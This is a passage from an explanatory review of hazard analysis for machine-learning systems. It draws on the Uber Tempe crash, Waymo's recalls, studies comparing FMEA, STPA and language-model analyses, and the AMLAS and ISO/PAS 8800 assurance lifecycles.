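The system detected an imminent collision with Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and any increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second.

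If avoiding a collision required a manoeuvre beyond its limits, Uber's driving system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If it still could not avoid the collision within its limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber told investigators that it had been concerned about extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

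The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how each of these choices affected the impact speed. The car hit Herzberg at about 17.4 metres per second. If it had started braking at once but within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 15.5 metres per second, because the braking would not have had time to build up. Constant braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 7.8 metres per second. With the strongest braking that police thought possible on that road, about 9 metres per second squared, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. These figures ignore the time the brakes take to respond, so the car might not have stopped in time even then. Still, removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the limit on how quickly the braking could build up had a larger effect.

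Volvo's emergency braking could have helped, but Uber's design switched it off while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 4.5 metres per second in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

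The operator was the remaining safeguard, and the NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the vehicle was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes. The Uber division that ran the tests had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road testing. It checked videos of its operators infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. A safety analyst could have taken these cases as evidence that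 the operators, who were the last safeguard, were unreliable.

Uber would not have identified this hazard from its crash records. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Waymo's recalls

Investigations this detailed are rare. Much of the public record on cars in commercial service consists of recall reports that manufacturers file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has filed at least eight since 2024. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means it updates their software or restricts where they may drive.

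| Recall | Vehicles | Triggering condition | What brought it to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Improperly towed pickup truck | Two cars hit the same truck in Phoenix | Software update |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole in an alley | A collision in Phoenix | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Collisions | New software, released in November 2024 |
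| December 2025 | 3,067 | School bus with its stop signals on | Field monitoring | Software update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded road with a higher speed limit | An empty car drove on at reduced speed | Restrictions on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Construction on freeways | At least 13 entries in April and May | Software update in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 entries in October and November | No freeway driving |
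| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | Cars did not stay stopped | Software update before the filing |

The number of recalled vehicles increased tenfold mainly because Waymo's fleet grew, so it doesn't show how dangerous each defect was. The recall dates can also be misleading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a November 2024 release, which came out about six months before Waymo filed the report.

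Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change to one part of the software can make another part dangerous. Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a function for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this function caused no trouble around school buses until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a correctly stopped car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Testing only whether the new predictions were more accurate might not have revealed this hazard.

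Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. By 17 November, every affected car had new software that no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped.

In the flooded-road recall, the car likewise responded wrongly to a danger it had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it slowed down for water that it might not be able to cross, but kept driving. On freeways, some cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, because they did not recognise the zone, or both. Testing how well the cars detect buses, water or cones would not reveal the errors of priority. These errors resemble the accurate outputs that Smith and colleagues classed as contributions to a hazard, although it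 is unclear from the filings whether a trained model or a written rule set the priorities.

### Problems that returned

Waymo's cars have had particular difficulty with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when one might be present. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

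Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, another car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

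California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents involving closed lanes.

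"Construction zone" is probably too broad a description of the triggering condition. A closure sign at a ramp looks different from a gap between cones, and a fix for one may not help with the other. A team that tested its new software on only one kind of closure could wrongly believe it had solved the problem. The public filings are not detailed enough to show whether the spring and autumn incidents had the same causes.

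The school-bus problem also came back. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. A remote assistant in Michigan was asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An analysis of the car's software alone would not have identified the assistant's answer as a cause. Analysts using STPA could have included the assistant in the control loop and asked what the assistant could see of the bus.

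In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's fix for school-bus safety violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

The incidents after the update are worrying, but they do not prove that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update. Suppose NHTSA's count covers those two months and nine school months afterwards, and the fix prevented three quarters of the incidents. Even if the fleet had not grown, there would be 225 incidents after the fix for every 200 before it. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus in each period.

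This inquiry was still open at the start of December 2026. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had no permanent fix for closed freeway lanes. Waymo's May filing on flooded roads describes the final remedy as still in development and the driving restrictions as an interim measure.

### Medical devices

In medicine, reported problems often start outside the algorithm. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning that were reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2010 and October 2021. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. For instance, a blurred scan can make a device's output useless even if the algorithm works as it did in testing.

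About 16% of the events involved harm, and another 66% had the potential to cause it. Lyell and colleagues attributed 93% of events to the device, including problems with its input data, and 7% to the way people used it. But the use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm, which works out to roughly half of the 19 or so use problems, compared with about one in eight device problems. The ratio is imprecise because there were so few use problems, but it is a good reason to include the people who use a device in its hazard analysis.

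The 82% figure is weaker evidence that the algorithms themselves are safe. A radiographer can see that a scan is blurred and report it. If the device overlooks a tumour on a clear scan, people may not notice it for months, and doctors may then treat it as an ordinary missed diagnosis without reporting the device. The study therefore describes the problems that people noticed and reported, which may differ a lot from those that occurred.

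### Uneven reports and missing causes

Which hazards get recorded depends on where people look for them. Austin's school buses had cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and the city's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. These counts also depend on how much the cars drove near school buses and how many of those buses had cameras, so they don't establish that the cars behaved three times as badly in Austin.

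When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles at that mileage. The rate per encounter with a stopped school bus must have been far higher, because very few of those miles led past one. The recall filing does not give the number of encounters needed to calculate that rate.

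Hazard records often omit causes. NHTSA's recall report form has a space for describing the cause, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Its description of the school-bus defect does explain how the behaviour arose. Engineers elsewhere can learn from the construction-zone filing that some cars prioritised wrongly while avoiding other hazards, but not what those hazards were.

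Incident databases can lose even more detail. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) attributes the construction-zone recall to cars failing to recognise and avoid the zones. It omits wrong priorities, the other possible reason that Waymo gives. An analyst who relied on this summary might collect more images of traffic cones and never examine how a car prioritises one danger over another.

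### Near misses and low crash rates

A near miss may leave no record outside the company that operates the system. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA learned of the collision the same day, received the required report within a week, and opened an investigation. If the car had missed the child by a few centimetres, any weakness that contributed to the collision might have left no trace outside Waymo's data. Companies can search their recordings for such cases, as Waymo did for the first school-bus event, but outsiders usually cannot.

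A low crash rate does not show which hazards remain either. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is important evidence about overall safety for a city deciding whether to allow the cars. But Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so they would not have raised the crash rate.

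The total mileage is also too small to rule out rare but deadly hazards. Suppose one combination of circumstances, such as a work crew behind a particular arrangement of cones, causes a death once every 500 million miles on average. The expected number of deaths in 270 million miles is then 0.54, and the chance of seeing none is *e*^−0.54, or about 58%. Even a fleet with an excellent safety record could therefore have several such hazards that have not yet caused a death.

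## Studies that compare methods and analysts

Accident records omit hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, so engineers depend on analysis to find them. Few researchers have tested how many hazards an analysis finds, or whether another team or method would find the same ones. Most of the closest studies examine either products that are unlikely to injure anyone or analyses written by language models.

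### First impressions of FMEA and STPA

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning products at six companies. Only two were engineers, and the group had no expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The participants then spent about ten minutes per method discussing how they might apply it to a product they knew.

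Participants liked the structure of both methods. They noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to consider how people interact with a product. STPA does, but they expected it to need more training and coordination between teams. Some thought it would be hard to divide a model into functions for FMEA or to draw it as a control structure for STPA. Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before trying it.

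The interviews cannot provide that evidence because nobody carried out an analysis. They are more informative about obstacles. For example, several participants said that their companies reward teams for launching products and that risk assessment can delay a launch.

### The same product analysed with both methods

In a second study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such generators. One researcher then led three FMEAs and three STPAs, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three colleagues commented on the drafts.

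| Part of the system | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the finished tool | 11 | 9 |

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that image generators are not safety-critical in the engineering sense. The losses they analysed include losses of creativity, diversity and reputation, but not injury, so their results may not apply to a car or an aircraft.

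Each method produced 47 entries, but this doesn't mean that they worked equally well, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units. The totals also depend on where the team stopped its analysis. It examined four of the six control actions in data filtering and three of the seven steps in the artist's work.

Rismani and colleagues describe the overlap between the methods' findings but do not quantify it. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. The generator could then serve some artists badly, because new words often come from marginalised groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as the staff responsible for ethical requirements delivering filtering rules too late for the product team to use.

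This difference is plausible, since FMEA examines steps and STPA examines who instructs whom. But the same person led both analyses using the same notes, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. With one analyst and one product, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

### Safety-critical systems and agreement between teams

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (2021) compares the four methods on automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. The study was motivated by the concern that conventional methods were made for standalone systems and may not suit automated vehicles. A comparison on one system can show what each method tends to find, but several teams would need to apply each method to rule out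 differences between analysts as the explanation.

According to guidance from the University of York, HAZOP and STPA are the two methods engineers use most often for autonomous driving. The guidance describes brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies as less effective because a car encounters so many different situations, although ISO 26262 suggests all four. This judgement from practice is useful, but a method's popularity doesn't show how many hazards it misses.

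No published experiment appears to have assigned separate teams to HAZOP, FMEA and STPA on a system with a learned component, and no study appears to have measured how far independent teams agree on the hazards of such a system. The closest figure comes from *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects. Two engineers separately reviewed each analysis and agreed on about 90% of their annotations.

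That figure probably overstates how far two teams would agree if they started from nothing. The reviewers had trained together and were checking existing text, and agreeing that an entry is right is easier than thinking of the same entry independently. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system, and regards such disagreement as legitimate, but he gives no experimental evidence for this expectation.

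### Hazard analysis with a language model

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that developers without safety training use a language model to carry out much of an STPA. Theirs is a position paper, so it argues for a practice and illustrates it without testing it against experts. The example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which they analysed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The work proceeds as follows:

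1. The model lists people and organisations that the product could affect, including indirectly. Developers choose which of them to analyse. The example has 20.
2. The model lists what each of them could lose, and the hazards that could lead to each loss. It produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards.
3. The model merges similar hazards, while a person supervises how broad the merged ones become. This left 50.
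4. The model suggests 10 to 15 controls for each hazard, such as an automatic alert or a human check. Developers judge their cost and relevance, then combine the best into a control structure.
5. The model looks for ways each control action could become unsafe, and for possible reasons. Developers decide what to change.

Ordinary STPA usually considers fewer affected groups and starts from a more complete control structure. The trail chatbot had almost no controls, so Hong and colleagues used the method to design some. Their first idea was a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. When they analysed it, they realised that the operator might stop looking at it, so they proposed automatic alerts and monthly check-ins with the operator.

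The model can analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but the resulting list needs careful editing. One of the 50 "hazards" is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. Another is that the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". The first could damage a habitat and the second could kill a hiker, so they need different controls. Hong and colleagues then worked out controls for three other hazards as illustrations, concerning personalisation, monitoring and consent. A hurried team could easily overlook a potentially fatal hazard in such a long list.

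### Scores against experts

The earliest tests used language models that are now several generations old. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. According to Siddique, 64% of the responses contained useful information. He also cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, in which experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT wrote.

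*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with published human analyses of emergency braking and of a system that manages electricity demand. When asked for a complete STPA in a single request, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions that the human analysts had found. When asked for one step at a time, it found all of them and added new ones. Experts who examined each answer before writing the next question produced the longest list.

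This is weaker evidence for ChatGPT than it sounds. The published analysis listed only four unsafe control actions for the braking command, roughly one for each standard type, so it was easy to match. The best result also includes the experts' work, and a human team given five or six more rounds might have added entries too.

Wording the questions to fit STPA raised the proportion of correct entries by about nine percentage points compared with plain questions. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than a general-purpose prompt. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports the related finding that precision, the share of entries that are correct, fell steadily as its method put more extraction queries to a model. A team that wants a long list therefore has to allow time to remove more wrong entries.

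Later tests of models working alone also found problems. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in the STPA and FRAM analyses that both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini produced. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on the piping diagram of a process plant. The models' HAZOP worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

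A model's output can get a high similarity score and still contain a serious mistake, because changing "too late" to "too early" alters only one word of a row but reverses the hazard. Researchers who test a model should therefore have experts judge what each row means.

Wu and colleagues tested more recent models. They gave 1,000 traffic situations from their collection to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In each situation, a car produces drive force that nobody requested. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how well people could avoid it. ISO 26262 uses these three ratings to determine the integrity level, or to assign a category below level A that needs only ordinary quality management.

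Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against the experts' text, and its scores correlated strongly with engineers' ratings on a sample. GPT-5.5 scored 0.98 for identifying the people at risk but only 0.20 for describing the chain of events, though no model scored higher on that measure. Wu and colleagues call the models' accounts plausible, which is hard to reconcile with such a low score. The score may be low partly because it penalises missing details. In one example, the experts mention a downhill road, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope.

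The risk ratings were also poor. The best score for the integrity level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the prompt asked for written reasoning first, the models put 41% of the cases that needed level A, B or C into the ordinary quality category, compared with 15% when it did not. Such a mistake could leave a dangerous function without safety requirements.

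Newer models may do better. But this test covers one malfunction of a powertrain, not of a learned component, and the models are given the failure at the start. The test therefore measures how well they describe and rate a known failure, not whether they would have identified it unaided.

### Nobody has the complete list

Experts can judge whether an entry is valid by reading it, but they can't measure what share of all hazards an analysis found, because nobody has a complete list of hazards for a real system. Even reference analyses are scarce. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, used language models to draft about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. They relied on comparisons between workflows and on expert opinion to evaluate the results, because few industrial reference studies were available. An expert reference contains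 only the hazards those experts found, so a model may get no credit for finding one they missed.

One way to estimate the total is to compare two teams, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there must be 30:

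20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The teams found 20 and 15 hazards, with 10 in common, so together they found 25 different hazards. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which suggests that 5 remain unseen. With such small numbers, chance can change the estimate a lot. The estimated total would be 37.5 if the teams had shared 8 hazards and 25 if they had shared 12.

The calculation also assumes that the teams work independently, that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same hazard. The invented cases below show what happens when one of these assumptions fails:

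| Situation | Team A | Team B | Shared | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Neither team can see another 20 hazards | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 hazards are easy to find and 90 are hard | 18 | 18 | 9 | 36 | 100 |
| "Team B" is a second run of the same language model | 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 30 |
| Half of the shared hazards go unrecognised | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 30 |

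The first two cases produce identical lists, so no calculation from those lists can distinguish them. Two teams of camera engineers might both start from the detector's mistakes and overlook the driver who trusts the braking too much. One person interviewed by Rismani and colleagues made a similar point about risk assessment: "we have inherent blind spots on the team". The team members had diverse backgrounds but still saw products from an American perspective.

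In the third case, each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Although the teams work independently, the estimate is barely a third of the true total, because most of the overlap comes from the easy hazards. Real hazards probably also vary in how easy they are to find. Most analysts will think of a missed pedestrian, but fewer will think of an old lane marking that the car measures correctly.

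Entries from different analyses are hard to match. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool, ran it with models from five vendors, and obtained 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. At first the tool matched entries by their identifiers and reported complete disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words helped, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings.

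Invalid entries also distort the estimate. If team B were a model that added 30 invalid entries to its 15 valid ones, the formula would give 20 × 45 / 10 = 90. Experts therefore have to remove invalid entries before anyone compares the lists.

### Combining people and models

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that a person and an AI fail together only when both miss the same hazard. Suppose an engineer misses 15% of hazards and a model misses 35%. If their misses are independent, about 5% of hazards are missed by both. If the model misses everything the engineer misses, adding it does not help.

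Siddique argues that the order of work matters too, because an engineer who reads a model's list first may think only of similar hazards. He calculates the share of hazards found under four arrangements, assuming that an engineer alone finds 85% and the model alone finds 65%:

| Arrangement | Share found |
|---|---|
| The model writes the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
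| Engineers do the analysis and the model helps with formatting and documents | 84% |
| An engineer writes the analysis, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique says he chose the values for illustration, so the ranking is a hypothesis. The 68% depends on the assumption that engineers who read the model's list first keep only about a sixth of their normal ability to find further hazards, even before accounting for any cut in working time. Without the assumed shared blind spots, the same formula would give 99.9% instead of 88%. The formula is also flawed, because it gives about 84% for one engineer and the model together, which is less than the engineer finds alone, even though the combined list includes everything the engineer found.

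Still, it takes little effort for engineers to write their own list before they read the model's, and doing so also keeps the two lists independent, as an overlap estimate requires. In the process that Hong and colleagues propose, however, the model makes the first suggestions at almost every stage.

Researchers could test analysts without a complete list of hazards by using accidents whose causes investigators have established. They could give several teams the design of the system as it stood before the accident, assign each team a method, and count how many of the known causes each team finds. The teams must not recognise the case, which rules out famous ones such as the Uber crash in Tempe. The investigation report may also be in a language model's training data, so a fair test of a model would need an accident whose report was published after the model was trained.

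## Where hazard analysis sits before, during and after training

Engineers have to analyse a trained component more than once, because its behaviour does not exist before training. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) describes a safety lifecycle for this problem that Kurd and Kelly first proposed in 2003. At the time, industry mostly limited neural networks to advisory roles because nobody could give a convincing argument that they were safe. The lifecycle was meant to make such an argument possible.

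### A lifecycle for networks that people can read

Kurd and colleagues draw their lifecycle as a W. The team starts at the top with written rules, goes down to train a network that contains them, comes back up to read the changed rules, and then does both again:

1. Before training, experts write what they know as if-then rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. Analysts identify the system's hazards and then work out how the rules could lead to them. Engineers call this second task functional hazard analysis.
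2. An algorithm builds the rules into a neural network. Training changes them and adds new ones.
3. Between rounds of training, another algorithm extracts the current rules. Analysts look for dangerous ones, and either correct them by hand or choose new training data.
4. After this training, analysts repeat the functional hazard analysis. This time they ask which further changes to the rules would be dangerous, and set limits that rule those changes out.
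5. The network can then keep learning, even in use, but only within the limits.

Suppose the experts' rule is "brake if an obstacle is less than 30 metres away and the car is moving faster than 8 metres per second". After a round of training, the extracted rule has a third condition, "and the road is dry", because the training recordings contained hardly any braking on wet roads. An analyst can quickly see from the rule that the car will not brake on wet roads, and can then delete the condition and ask for wet-road recordings. In step 4, the analyst might allow later learning to raise the 30-metre threshold but never to lower it.

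This only works if the extracted rules describe the network correctly and a person can understand them. Kurd and colleagues therefore chose "hybrid" networks, whose structure corresponds to rules. Kurd and Kelly later applied the approach to one such network in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007).

A modern image detector has no rules like the ones Kurd and Kelly's experts wrote. One frame from an ordinary high-definition camera contains more than 6 million numbers, and a safety engineer would learn nothing from a rule about the brightness of a few thousand of them. Teams that work with deep networks rely on less direct evidence. They write requirements for the training data instead of rules. Between rounds of training, they test the network on images it has not seen and group its errors to find their causes.

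A test covers only the images in it, so it is weaker in this respect than the rule it replaces, which covers every input that meets its conditions, including inputs nobody has thought of. Mathematical proofs can partly make up for this by showing that small changes to an image will not change the output. But Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that these techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

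### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes a six-stage lifecycle for components that people cannot read as rules. Each stage adds a part to an assurance argument, a structured case that links the claim that the component is safe to the evidence for it.

| Stage | What the team does |
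|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | Writes requirements for the data, then prepares separate sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and chooses one |
| 5. Verification | Has people who did not develop the model test it on data the developers have never seen |
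| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system and monitors it in use |

The system's hazards enter AMLAS at stage 1, but only as safety requirements. AMLAS has no method for finding hazards, and its argument includes the assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified the right requirements. If those engineers overlooked the danger of braking hard on an empty road, a team could complete all six stages for a pedestrian detector without limiting its false alarms. To close this gap, the same York programme has published SACE, separate guidance for the whole system. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS.

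Findings at any stage can lead the team to revise an earlier one. If the model fails verification under some condition, the team may have to collect more data, train differently or reconsider the requirements. At stage 6, the team also uses the earlier tests to log the wrong outputs it expects, so that the designers can prepare the rest of the system for them. For example, if the detector loses a pedestrian behind an obstacle for a few frames, the car can ignore the gap because a real person does not vanish.

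A problem found in use can send developers all the way back to the original hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues report that this happened with a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map, a hazardous condition the designers had not identified. A test that checked only the classification would have counted this output as a success.

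The evidence for AMLAS consists mainly of worked examples, including a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. An independent team also applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues describe this as some evidence that the method is applicable, and are still evaluating how well it works. The examples show that teams can follow the six stages, but not that doing so makes the components safer.

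### Two ISO documents for road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers two kinds of functional insufficiency. The first is a gap in the specification of what the vehicle is meant to do, such as Uber's failure to require its software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The second is a shortfall in the specification or performance of part of the system, such as a detector that misses people in dark coats. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it would cover neither problem.

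After its clauses on hazards, insufficiencies and triggering conditions, ISO 21448 has one on changes that reduce the risk, such as restricting the function or handing control to the driver. At the end of that clause, the changes are fed back into the specification. According to *Driving safety forward*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, verification then checks the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that the team has already identified, while validation has to cover enough of the operating environment to discover triggering conditions that nobody knew about.

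ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the AI elements in a vehicle. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers functions that do not depend on perceiving the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The document does not cover hazard analysis, but it requires other kinds of safety analysis.

According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), hazard analysis of the data should cover the requirements for a dataset, its design and its implementation. The team must also analyse the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, the elements of its design, to determine whether it can meet its safety requirements. Further analysis is based on test results.

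The team must also tell the developers of the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only some of its possible inputs. This matters because the team that trains a detector usually cannot change the car's speed, its other sensors or the roads it uses. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the same need in a much simpler system, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, and calls for repeated feedback between the AI system and the safety concept of the system around it.

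Setting the component's targets is a weak point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the component. The paper argues that the older standards do not provide this breakdown for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) also found little work that systematically derives requirements for trained components and links them to the system's requirements.

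An early analysis can also wrongly exclude a component from later analyses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function for hands-free motorway driving. A trained component helps decide whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

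Abbaspour and colleagues put this hazard in the ordinary quality category under ISO 26262, below the four integrity levels. They rated the possible injuries as severe, but the situation as improbable and the car as normally controllable, since the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs further assessment however rare the situation is, because it can injure someone and drivers cannot always control it. A team that stopped after the ISO 26262 rating might never have written safety requirements for the component.

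The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues then derive also need checking. One sets a minimum of 99% correct decisions about the road and a maximum of one false decision in ten hours. Another requires the component to calculate its confidence at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a decision, 99% accuracy permits at least 1,800 errors in ten hours, not one. They present their list as a proof of concept, but the mismatch shows why a team should convert all such limits to the same unit.

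ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800 with a series of standards. The first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, will define the vocabulary and concepts. It became a registered project in October 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* describes a technical report begun in June.

### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for BSI, follows one component through a single pass of the lifecycle. The component finds road signs in camera images, and the surrounding system is an automated car that has to stop at stop signs.

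The engineers responsible for the whole car first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From this, the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking, they derive three safety requirements:

- The component detects a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct place, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in less than 1% of frames.
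- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

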